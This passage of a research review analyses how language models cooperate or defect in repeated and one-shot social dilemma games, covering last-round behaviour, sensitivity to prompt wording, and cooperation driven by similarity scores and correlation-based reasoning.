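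Over whole games, most of the cheaper models cooperated at least as much with themselves as with other models. They may have done so without recognising their copies, because a reciprocator that plays against itself meets another reciprocator, whereas some of its other partners defect from the start. A fair comparison would include only pairs in which both players had cooperated for nine rounds. Even then, the models would have had no direct information about who their partner was.

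The size of the payoffs also affects how models play, even though rescaling the payoffs doesn't change the case for cooperating or defecting. This effect is difficult to explain if cooperation is a fixed value. *More at Stake* (2026) reports that when no payoff was above 1, all five models tested cooperated more when told to adopt a selfish persona than when told to adopt a cooperative one. When the payoffs were larger, Claude and Gemini cooperated more with the cooperative persona.

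Results from one model may not apply to its successors either. Last-round cooperation rose from 32% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 59% in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Average cooperation across Affonso's cooperation games also changed over several generations, rising from 8% to 57% in Google's Flash models and falling from 50% to 1.5% between OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

### Responding to the horizon but not to the last round

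A model may have learned that games with a fixed end call for less cooperation but still fail to detect when the end has come. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* found this in the largest of six Qwen 2.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

In this experiment, each player in a group of four received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. A player who contributed one token therefore lost 0.6 tokens, while the group as a whole gained 0.6. In ten-round games, people's contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens per round, but the models' contributions mostly stayed level or rose.

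When the prompt gave a probability that the game would continue, the largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more than when the game had a known end. Smaller models contributed about the same in both cases. But even the largest model usually contributed its normal amount when the prompt identified the final round.

Self-interested reciprocators should contribute while doing so can influence others, then stop in the last round. Players who knew they were exact copies and reasoned from correlation should contribute everything whether or not the game had a known end, since each would gain 0.6 of a token for every token that each of the four contributed. The largest Qwen model followed neither pattern. According to the study, the model had learned to associate a known end with lower contributions and applied this association without working out what to do in each round.

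That conclusion may apply only to small models. The models in the study were much weaker than Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, which both clearly responded to the last round.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared how six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, played games with fixed and random endings. It copied the design of Dal Bó's experiment with people, in which the fixed games lasted one, two or four rounds. In that experiment, people cooperated 38% of the time in games with a 75% chance of continuing after each round, and 21% of the time in games of exactly four rounds. The models also cooperated more when future interaction was possible, but they adjusted less than people did to changes in the game.

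Average rates like these can't show how a player responds to the end of a longer game. A player that defects only in the last of four rounds has the same 75% cooperation rate as one that defects only in the first.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against each other and against programs such as tit-for-tat. Games had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, depending on the tournament. The prompts included this probability, an instruction to maximise total score and a request to explain each move. In one game with a 25% chance of ending after each round, Gemini mentioned that chance and its opponent's earlier defections as reasons to defect.

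Payne and Alloui-Cros concluded from nearly 32,000 such explanations that the models considered how long the game might last and that this influenced their moves. Gemini adapted to the conditions and exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in tournaments where this hurt them badly.

When a game has a 75% chance of ending after each round, a self-interested player can expect too few future rounds to make cooperation worthwhile, even with a partner that uses grim trigger. This makes a high stopping probability a useful check on last-round results. A model that cooperates both here and in a known last round is either cooperating for a reason that doesn't depend on future rounds or ignoring the prompt's information about them.

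Pal and colleagues also stated a stopping probability in some of their prompts and raised it from 1% to 50%. This had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4's strategy and almost none on Llama's. GPT-5 became less likely to restore cooperation after it had exploited its partner or after both had defected. Pal and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment by Elif Akata and others, in which GPT-4 defected in every round if the prompt mentioned even a very small stopping probability. GPT-4o did not react this way.

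### Why a model might cooperate in round 10

Pal and colleagues' other experiments help to narrow down why four of their five models cooperated in the last round. In one, the researchers described a single game and told each model that there would be no further interaction with the other agent. In another, they described a game of "several rounds", said that both players had just cooperated, and added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points". The table shows how many times each model cooperated when asked each question 50 times, along with its choice in the last of ten rounds.

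| Model | One-shot game | After mutual cooperation, told to maximise its points | Last of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | Cooperated |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 12 | Cooperated |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 15 | Cooperated |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 50 | Defected |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | Cooperated |

GPT-5 defected when no more rounds would follow and cooperated when more might follow, even when told to maximise its own points. These are the choices one would expect from a self-interested reciprocator.

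Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o are harder to explain. Both always defected in a one-shot game, so they were not acting only on a concern for any partner's points. They may instead have learned that it is fair to repay a partner who has cooperated nine times. Developers train models to be considerate, and a person with similar feelings might also cooperate at the end of a friendly game. But this sense of fairness would have to be easy to override. Without the added sentence, all five models cooperated in all 50 trials after mutual cooperation, but Claude Sonnet 4 never did when the sentence was included, even though more rounds might have followed. The prompts for the ten-round games defined each player's reward as its total points but did not tell the model to maximise them.

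Another possibility is that the models didn't realize the game was ending. In the one-shot game, they were told outright that there would be no further interaction. In the ten-round game, they had to infer this from being told that the interaction lasted ten rounds and that it was now round 10. They also had to answer with one letter, so a model that doesn't reason before answering had no chance to work this out. GPT-5, the only model to defect, was set to reason at length. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before answering and still cooperated.

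Researchers could test this by adding the sentence about no further interaction to the round 10 prompt. If Claude Sonnet 4 then defected, its original cooperation in that round probably came from overlooking the ending. If it still cooperated, the nine previous rounds of cooperation would be the more likely reason.

The models may also have been imitating what people write about these games. Texts about repeated prisoner's dilemmas often praise cooperation and tit-for-tat, while texts about the one-shot game explain why defection is the dominant choice. A model trained on both could defect in a one-shot game and cooperate in every round of a repeated one without working out which move is better.

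One of Pal and colleagues' variations supports this explanation. They changed the payoffs so that mutual cooperation and mutual defection both gave each player 10 points, while a player who defected on a cooperator got 20 and left the cooperator with nothing. Mutual cooperation was then no better than mutual defection, and defecting always gained a player 10 points, so neither self-interest nor fairness gave a player much reason to cooperate. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama still cooperated in all 50 first-round trials, while GPT-5 did so in only eight. The first three models seem to have responded to the game's familiar form rather than its payoffs.

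Some of Llama's cooperation may have an even simpler cause, a preference for the letter L or for the option mentioned first. Pal and colleagues always used L for cooperation and mentioned it first, and Llama cooperated in every one-shot trial of their experiment. Affonso varied the letters and their order, and Llama cooperated only 20% of the time, more often after its partner had defected than after its partner had cooperated. The description of Affonso's method suggests that the letter for cooperation could even change between rounds, which might have made the history hard to follow.

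Correlation-based reasoning could also explain why a model defects in a one-shot game but cooperates in round 10. In a one-shot game it has no information about its partner, but by round 10 the two have made the same move nine times. A player that started by treating every match probability as equally likely would now put the chance of another match at 10/11, well above the 5/7 needed to justify cooperating. But this reasoning would be mistaken, because both players cooperated in all nine rounds. Those rounds suggest that the partner will cooperate again, but not that it would defect if the player did.

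Models may use better evidence of correlation when they have it. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel found that seven frontier models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves.

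## Language models told or shown that their partner is similar

A model that cooperates in round 10 with an unidentified partner could be repaying nine rounds of cooperation, following a habit, or overlooking the ending. Some experimenters avoid these explanations by using a single round and giving the players information about how similar they are. If a player defects against a dissimilar partner and cooperates with a similar one, neither reciprocity nor general kindness can explain the difference.

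### Policies that observe their difference

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, people submit policies, and each policy receives a noisy measure of how much the two differ before it moves. In the simplest example, a policy consists of a threshold and cooperates if the measured difference is no greater than it. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy.

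Two policies with thresholds of 1 always cooperate with each other. Mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points, mutual defection earns each 1, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Suppose one person lowers their threshold to 0.9. Their policy defects 20% of the time, because the threshold has fallen by 0.1 and the gap between the policies has grown by 0.1. The partner's policy responds to the same gap by defecting 10% of the time. The person gains 0.2 points on average from defecting more often, but they lose 0.3 from the partner's defections, so they do better to keep the threshold at 1.

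If defecting on a cooperator earned 5 points, as it usually does here, the person would gain 0.08 points from the same change. Full cooperation would then require a measure more than twice as sensitive to the gap.

Neural networks don't easily find these equilibria by themselves. When two policies start at random and take turns learning the best reply to each other, they generally end up defecting against each other. Policies did find partially cooperative equilibria when they were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against randomly generated policies.

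This shows that information about similarity can sustain cooperation without later rounds, but not that the policies reasoned from correlation. They had practised cooperating with copies, and a change to either policy also changed the other's input. By contrast, a language model that reads a similarity score in its prompt will not lower that score by defecting.

### Nine models and a similarity score

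Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a player who defected on a cooperator got 3 and the cooperator got 0. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and gave it a score, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, for how similarly the two agents "reason and come to conclusions when facing the same strategic problem". They also told it that both agents were independently trying to maximise their own points and that both saw this information.

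When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The table shows what happened as the score rose.

| Model | Response to a rising similarity score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switched sharply from defection to full cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Moved gradually from defection to full cooperation |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Moved from defection to full cooperation |
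| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but 0% above that |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defected at every score |
| GPT-4o | Chose largely at random, cooperating slightly more at higher scores |

The six models in the first three rows always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. Kundu and colleagues sampled each decision only ten times, so small differences mean little, but a change from always defecting to always cooperating is far too large to be chance.

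These six models behaved as correlation-based reasoning predicts. They didn't cooperate with every partner, and they had no earlier rounds to reciprocate or later rounds to influence. GPT-5.4 mini behaved as a self-interested causal reasoner would. Kundu and colleagues chose most of the models partly for their low cost, so larger models from the same companies may respond differently.

### How much similarity is enough

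To describe these choices, Kundu and colleagues propose the *b-similarity equilibrium*. Two players start with the same strategy, and each assumes that if it switches to another, its partner will make the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise keep the original. The original strategy is an equilibrium if no switch would raise a player's expected score. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when *b* is 0, while at *b* = 1 the players are exact copies and must use whichever shared strategy earns them the most.

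In this experiment, two cooperators earn 2 points each. A player that switches to defection gets 1 point if its partner switches too and 3 if it doesn't. If *b* is the probability that the partner switches too, the player expects *b* + 3(1 − *b*) = 3 − 2*b* points, which is more than 2 only if *b* is below 1/2. Two defectors earn 1 point each, and a player that switches to cooperation expects 2*b*, which is more than 1 only if *b* is above 1/2. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium when *b* is above 1/2, and mutual defection is the only one when *b* is below 1/2. Spohn's dependency equilibria, by contrast, always include mutual defection.

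The threshold is this simple because cooperating in this game lowers a player's score by 1 point and raises its partner's by 2, whatever the partner does. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the shift from defection to cooperation is gradual as *b* rises. Both players always defect if *b* is at most 1/4 and always cooperate if it is at least 2/3. In between, each cooperates with probability (4*b* − 1)/(1 + *b*), which is 2/3 when *b* is 1/2.

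A model may also interpret "60% similar" differently from Kundu and colleagues. It could take the score as the probability that the two moves match, as in the earlier calculation of the 5/7 threshold. The table compares the two interpretations for a score of *p*, using the payoffs in this experiment.

| What the model takes *p* to mean | Expected score for cooperating | Expected score for defecting | Cooperation is better if *p* exceeds |
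|---|---|---|---|
| The partner follows its reasoning, and otherwise defects | 2*p* | 1 | 50% |
| The partner follows its reasoning, and otherwise cooperates | 2 | 3 − 2*p* | 50% |
| The partner makes the same move, and otherwise the opposite one | 2*p* | 3 − 2*p* | 75% |

A model that reached full cooperation at 60% and one that reached it at 80% could therefore both have calculated correctly. When Kundu and colleagues had Gemini reason at length, it defected below 50% and cooperated above that, as their equilibrium predicts.

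Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference, which counts against the idea that the models cooperated only because the stakes were low. Raising what a cooperator gives its partner from 2 points to 5 or 10 lowers the predicted threshold for cooperation from 50% to 20% or 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma accordingly came close to full cooperation at scores between 10% and 30%.

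These results fit correlation-based reasoning well, but a model that cares more about similar partners would make the same choices. Suppose it values its partner's points at 60% of its own when the similarity score is 60%. By cooperating, it gives up 1 point, but its partner gains 2, which it values as 1.2 of its own. Such a model would also have thresholds of 50%, 20% and 10%. Fixing the partner's move in advance and telling the model so would distinguish the two explanations.

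### What the models wrote before choosing

The models' written reasoning suggests that most of them weren't acting out of concern for their partner. Kundu and colleagues had another language model check each explanation for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising its own points was an important justification for every model. The argument that similar players would reach the same decision became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers, while concern for the players' combined total was mostly absent. Written reasoning may not reveal what determined a choice, but here it is consistent with how the models responded to the payoffs.

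Some answers contain the whole calculation. At a score of 40%, Qwen assumed that its partner would copy its decision with probability 0.4 and otherwise defect. It calculated an expected 0.8 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, derived the 50% threshold, and defected. At 50%, where the two moves have the same expected payoff, Kimi cooperated in one answer and defected in another.

GPT-5.4 mini used similarity differently. At a similarity score of 100%, it first concluded that defection was better whichever move its partner made, and only then used the similarity to predict that its partner would reason the same way and also defect.

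Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned in both ways. In one answer at 80%, it treated the score as the chance of a matching move and cooperated because it expected 1.6 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. In another, it reasoned like GPT-5.4 mini and defected, as it did at 100%. This may explain its odd pattern, since a score of 100% makes the calculation favour cooperation most strongly but may also lead a model to think that both players will find the textbook answer.

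More capable models seem to favour evidential reasoning when researchers ask about it directly. Caspar Oesterheld and others found this trend in 2025 using a set of questions about problems like Newcomb's. According to Kundu and colleagues, Anthropic found the same correlation between a model's capability and its attitude to evidential decision theory when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

If the trend continues, correlation-based cooperation between copies could become more common. But a model that favours evidential decision theory has this reason to cooperate only if it believes its partner is similar. All the modern models in Kundu and colleagues' experiment defected when the prompt didn't mention similarity, including the six that cooperated fully when told the similarity was 100%. Defecting against an unidentified partner in a last round is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons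 causally.

### Scores that contain only noise

A similarity score should matter only if it is evidence of how the partner will choose. To test whether models understand this, Kundu and colleagues repeated the experiment and told five models where the score came from. The sources included difficult exam questions, moral dilemmas, a personality test and questions about Newcomb-like problems. Two other sources were random sequences of coin tosses or die rolls that the experimenters had assigned to each agent, so they revealed nothing about it.

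The source of the similarity score made little difference, although the prompt encouraged models to consider its relevance. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more when their random sequence supposedly matched their partner's. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the random sources as irrelevant, yet when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

A strong prior belief that the partner was similar can't explain this, because a model with that belief would have cooperated at every random score, including 0%, and when it received no score. The wording of the prompt may be part of the explanation. It introduced the similarity score with "Here is the twist", which suggests that the score ought to change the answer. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated even when the prompt said that a score existed but was unavailable.

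Other changes in wording also affected whether the models cooperated. A partner that is 20% different is 80% similar, so a model that reasons from correlation should treat the two descriptions alike. Gemini mostly did, but when the prompt described differences, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was 0%, and Claude always defected. When the prompt named a source for the similarity score, Claude generally cooperated at 60% or more and no longer stopped cooperating at the highest scores.

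The models also misjudged how similar they were. Kundu and colleagues calculated real similarity scores for pairs of models by comparing their answers to the same questions. They then showed each model another model's answers and reasoning, but not its own, and had it judge how similar the two were. When the models later played the prisoner's dilemma, they saw only the resulting score. The table gives their average payoffs, which would be 1 if everyone defected and 2 if everyone cooperated.

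| Source of the score | Score from comparing answers | Score from the models' own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality test | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |

The models answered the exam questions so differently that the calculated similarity scores led them to defect almost every time. When they judged similarity themselves from the same material, they cooperated much more, because they rated each other as similar despite the different answers. Neither kind of score guarantees that the partner will make the same choice in the game. A model that trusts a high score and cooperates with GPT-5.4 mini will get 0 points.

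A model can reason from correlation and still be wrong about how strong the correlation is. The experiment shows that many models will use information about their partner's similarity when they have it, but it doesn't show that they can tell whether that information is reliable.

### Shared names and shared reasoning

In practice, a model may know only its partner's name, not a score for how alike they are. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing themselves. The models knew the game would last 20 rounds. In each round, each player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each point a player contributed reduced its own total by 0.2 points and raised its partner's by 0.8.

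Correlation-based reasoning should favour contributing even if the partner is not an exact copy. By the same calculation as before, contributing a point is worthwhile if there is more than a one-in-four chance that it means the partner will contribute one too. A self-interested model that thought it was playing itself should therefore have contributed everything, including in the last round.

In the two-player games, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B, so no model actually played itself. Long and Teplica also varied whether they told the models to prioritise the common good, told them to prioritise their own payoff, or gave them only the rules. They ran the experiment twice. The first time, they reminded the models every round who their partner was and asked them to explain their reasoning. The second time, they reworded the prompts and dropped both the reminders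 and the request for reasoning.

The table shows how much the average contribution changed when a model thought it was playing itself and both players had the same instruction.

| Model | Common good, first version | Common good, second version | Own payoff, first version | Own payoff, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
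| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

In the first version, models that prioritised their own payoff contributed 2 to 3.3 points more when they thought they were playing themselves, which correlation-based reasoning would explain. In the second version, this increase nearly disappeared, and two of the models contributed slightly less. Perhaps the models considered their similarity only when Long and Teplica asked them for their reasoning, but the wording and the reminders also changed, so we can't tell from this experiment which change mattered.

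The results for models told to prioritise the common good are harder to explain. Telling them that they were playing themselves made all four contribute less in the first version, whereas correlation-based reasoning or a preference for one's own kind would lead them to contribute at least as much as before. Long and Teplica suggest that the models may have been wary of defection. The models' written reasoning rarely discussed what it meant to play themselves, though some answers mentioned that both players had similar reasoning abilities.

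Some of the models defected in the last round. Llama 4 always did so in the second version, regardless of its instructions. Qwen3 did so in the first version but not always in the second.

Long and Teplica also had four real copies of each model play together with the same instructions. When the copies were told to prioritise their own payoff, telling them that they were playing with copies raised Qwen3's contributions by up to 2.5 points and lowered Llama 4's. It made no significant difference for GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

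A name may have such mixed effects because it doesn't show whether a model's partner will reason as the model does. Two copies of GPT-4o can have different instructions, and two models from different companies can reach the same conclusion by the same argument. This would explain a result from Za and colleagues, who, according to Kundu and colleagues, told models whether their partner would reach the same conclusion as they did. In their analysis of more than 200,000 decisions, models cooperated as much with a correlated stranger as with a correlated copy.

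The result is good evidence against the idea that models simply prefer their own kind. It also suggests that experimenters shouldn't rely on a model's name to convey correlation. Za and colleagues found substantial differences between model families, so one family's response to a copy may not predict another's well.

Similar models can also cooperate more without knowing that they are similar. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* compared the internal representations (the patterns of numbers models use to encode information) of 276 pairs of models. Pairs with more similar representations cooperated significantly more, even after the researchers accounted for factors such as differences in performance. The researchers measured this similarity themselves, so the result is not evidence that the models reasoned about it. Similar models may just coordinate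 more easily or have more compatible habits.

### Agents that treat themselves as part of the world

In a real last round, a player usually has to infer its partner's similarity from what has happened so far. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives a theory of how it might do so. An ordinary learning agent considers hypotheses about its environment, including the other players, but treats its own policy as separate. An *embedded Bayesian agent* considers hypotheses about whole universes that include itself. It is therefore uncertain about its own future moves as well as its partner's, and revises its predictions of both as it observes what each does.

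Suppose an agent thinks there is a 40% chance that both players will cooperate in round 10 because they share a procedure, and a 40% chance that both will defect for the same reason. In the remaining 20% of cases, the players' choices are unrelated and all four pairs of moves are equally likely. Before it decides, the agent thinks its partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If it supposes that it will cooperate, it rules out the cases in which it defects, and the chance that its partner cooperates rises to 90%. If it supposes that it will defect, that chance falls to 10%. With the usual payoffs, the expected score is then 2.7 points for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting.

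An ordinary agent that thinks its partner is 50% likely to cooperate, whichever move it makes itself, would expect 1.5 points for cooperating and 3 for defecting. The embedded agent may agree with the ordinary agent about how likely each universe is, but it chooses differently because it treats its own choice as evidence about which universe it is in.

The theory also gives such agents a reason to expect similarity before they have observed any. In one version, agents start out treating simpler universes as more likely. A universe in which two agents share a procedure is simpler to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because the description has to give the procedure only once.

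In an *embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best one given how similar the agents actually are. In a *subjective* embedded equilibrium, each policy only has to be the best one given its agent's beliefs, including those about the similarity. The researchers prove that embedded Bayesian agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if the true universe is among those they consider possible.

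The difference matters for last-round cooperation because an agent that always cooperates in the last round never learns what its partner does when the agent defects. It may keep cooperating because it believes in a correlation that doesn't exist, much as a learner can keep a false estimate of a move it never tries.

### Inferring similarity from a shared history

Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, applied this theory to agents built on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that include language models. They report that these agents consistently converge to stable cooperation when planning optimally in simple social dilemmas, where classical game theory predicts mutual defection. They attribute this to similarity inference, in which an agent works out from behaviour whether its partner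 is similar and, if so, treats its own inclination to cooperate as evidence that the partner will cooperate too.

This experiment comes closest to the last-round test because the agents have information about earlier behaviour when they make their final decision. Kundu and colleagues report that the agents received either a complete history of their direct interaction or a record of how each had played separately against the same NPCs (non-player characters, which neither agent controls). The two kinds of history could lead to cooperation for different reasons.

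A player's history with its partner can be both evidence that the two are similar and a reason to reciprocate. After nine rounds of mutual cooperation, however, it is weak evidence of similarity.

Suppose a player initially thinks there is a 1% chance that its partner runs the same procedure, and that an unrelated partner would cooperate in each of the nine rounds with probability 0.9. A copy would have matched every move, so nine rounds of mutual cooperation multiply the odds of a shared procedure by about 2.6. This raises the 1% chance to only about 2.5%, far below what correlation-based cooperation requires.

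A record of each player's separate play against the same NPCs can be much more informative. Suppose both players faced nine situations in which an unrelated player would have matched the first player's choice half the time. Nine matches then multiply the odds that the players share a procedure by 512, which raises the probability from 1% to about 84%. The player also has no favor from the partner to return, although a model might still reward the partner for having treated the NPCs well.

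A player can infer what its partner is like without evidential reasoning. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained made such inferences and cooperated under mutual pressure, but that pressure gives a player no reason to cooperate in a final decision.

Direct histories can also separate similarity from reciprocity if they include some defection. Suppose both players defected in rounds 2, 5 and 7 and cooperated in the other six of the first nine rounds. Their matching moves are better evidence of a shared procedure than nine rounds of mutual cooperation would be, but each player has less cooperation to reciprocate. Compared with how it would act after nine cooperative rounds, a model that mainly reciprocates should be less likely to cooperate in round 10, while a model that mainly infers similarity should be more likely to.
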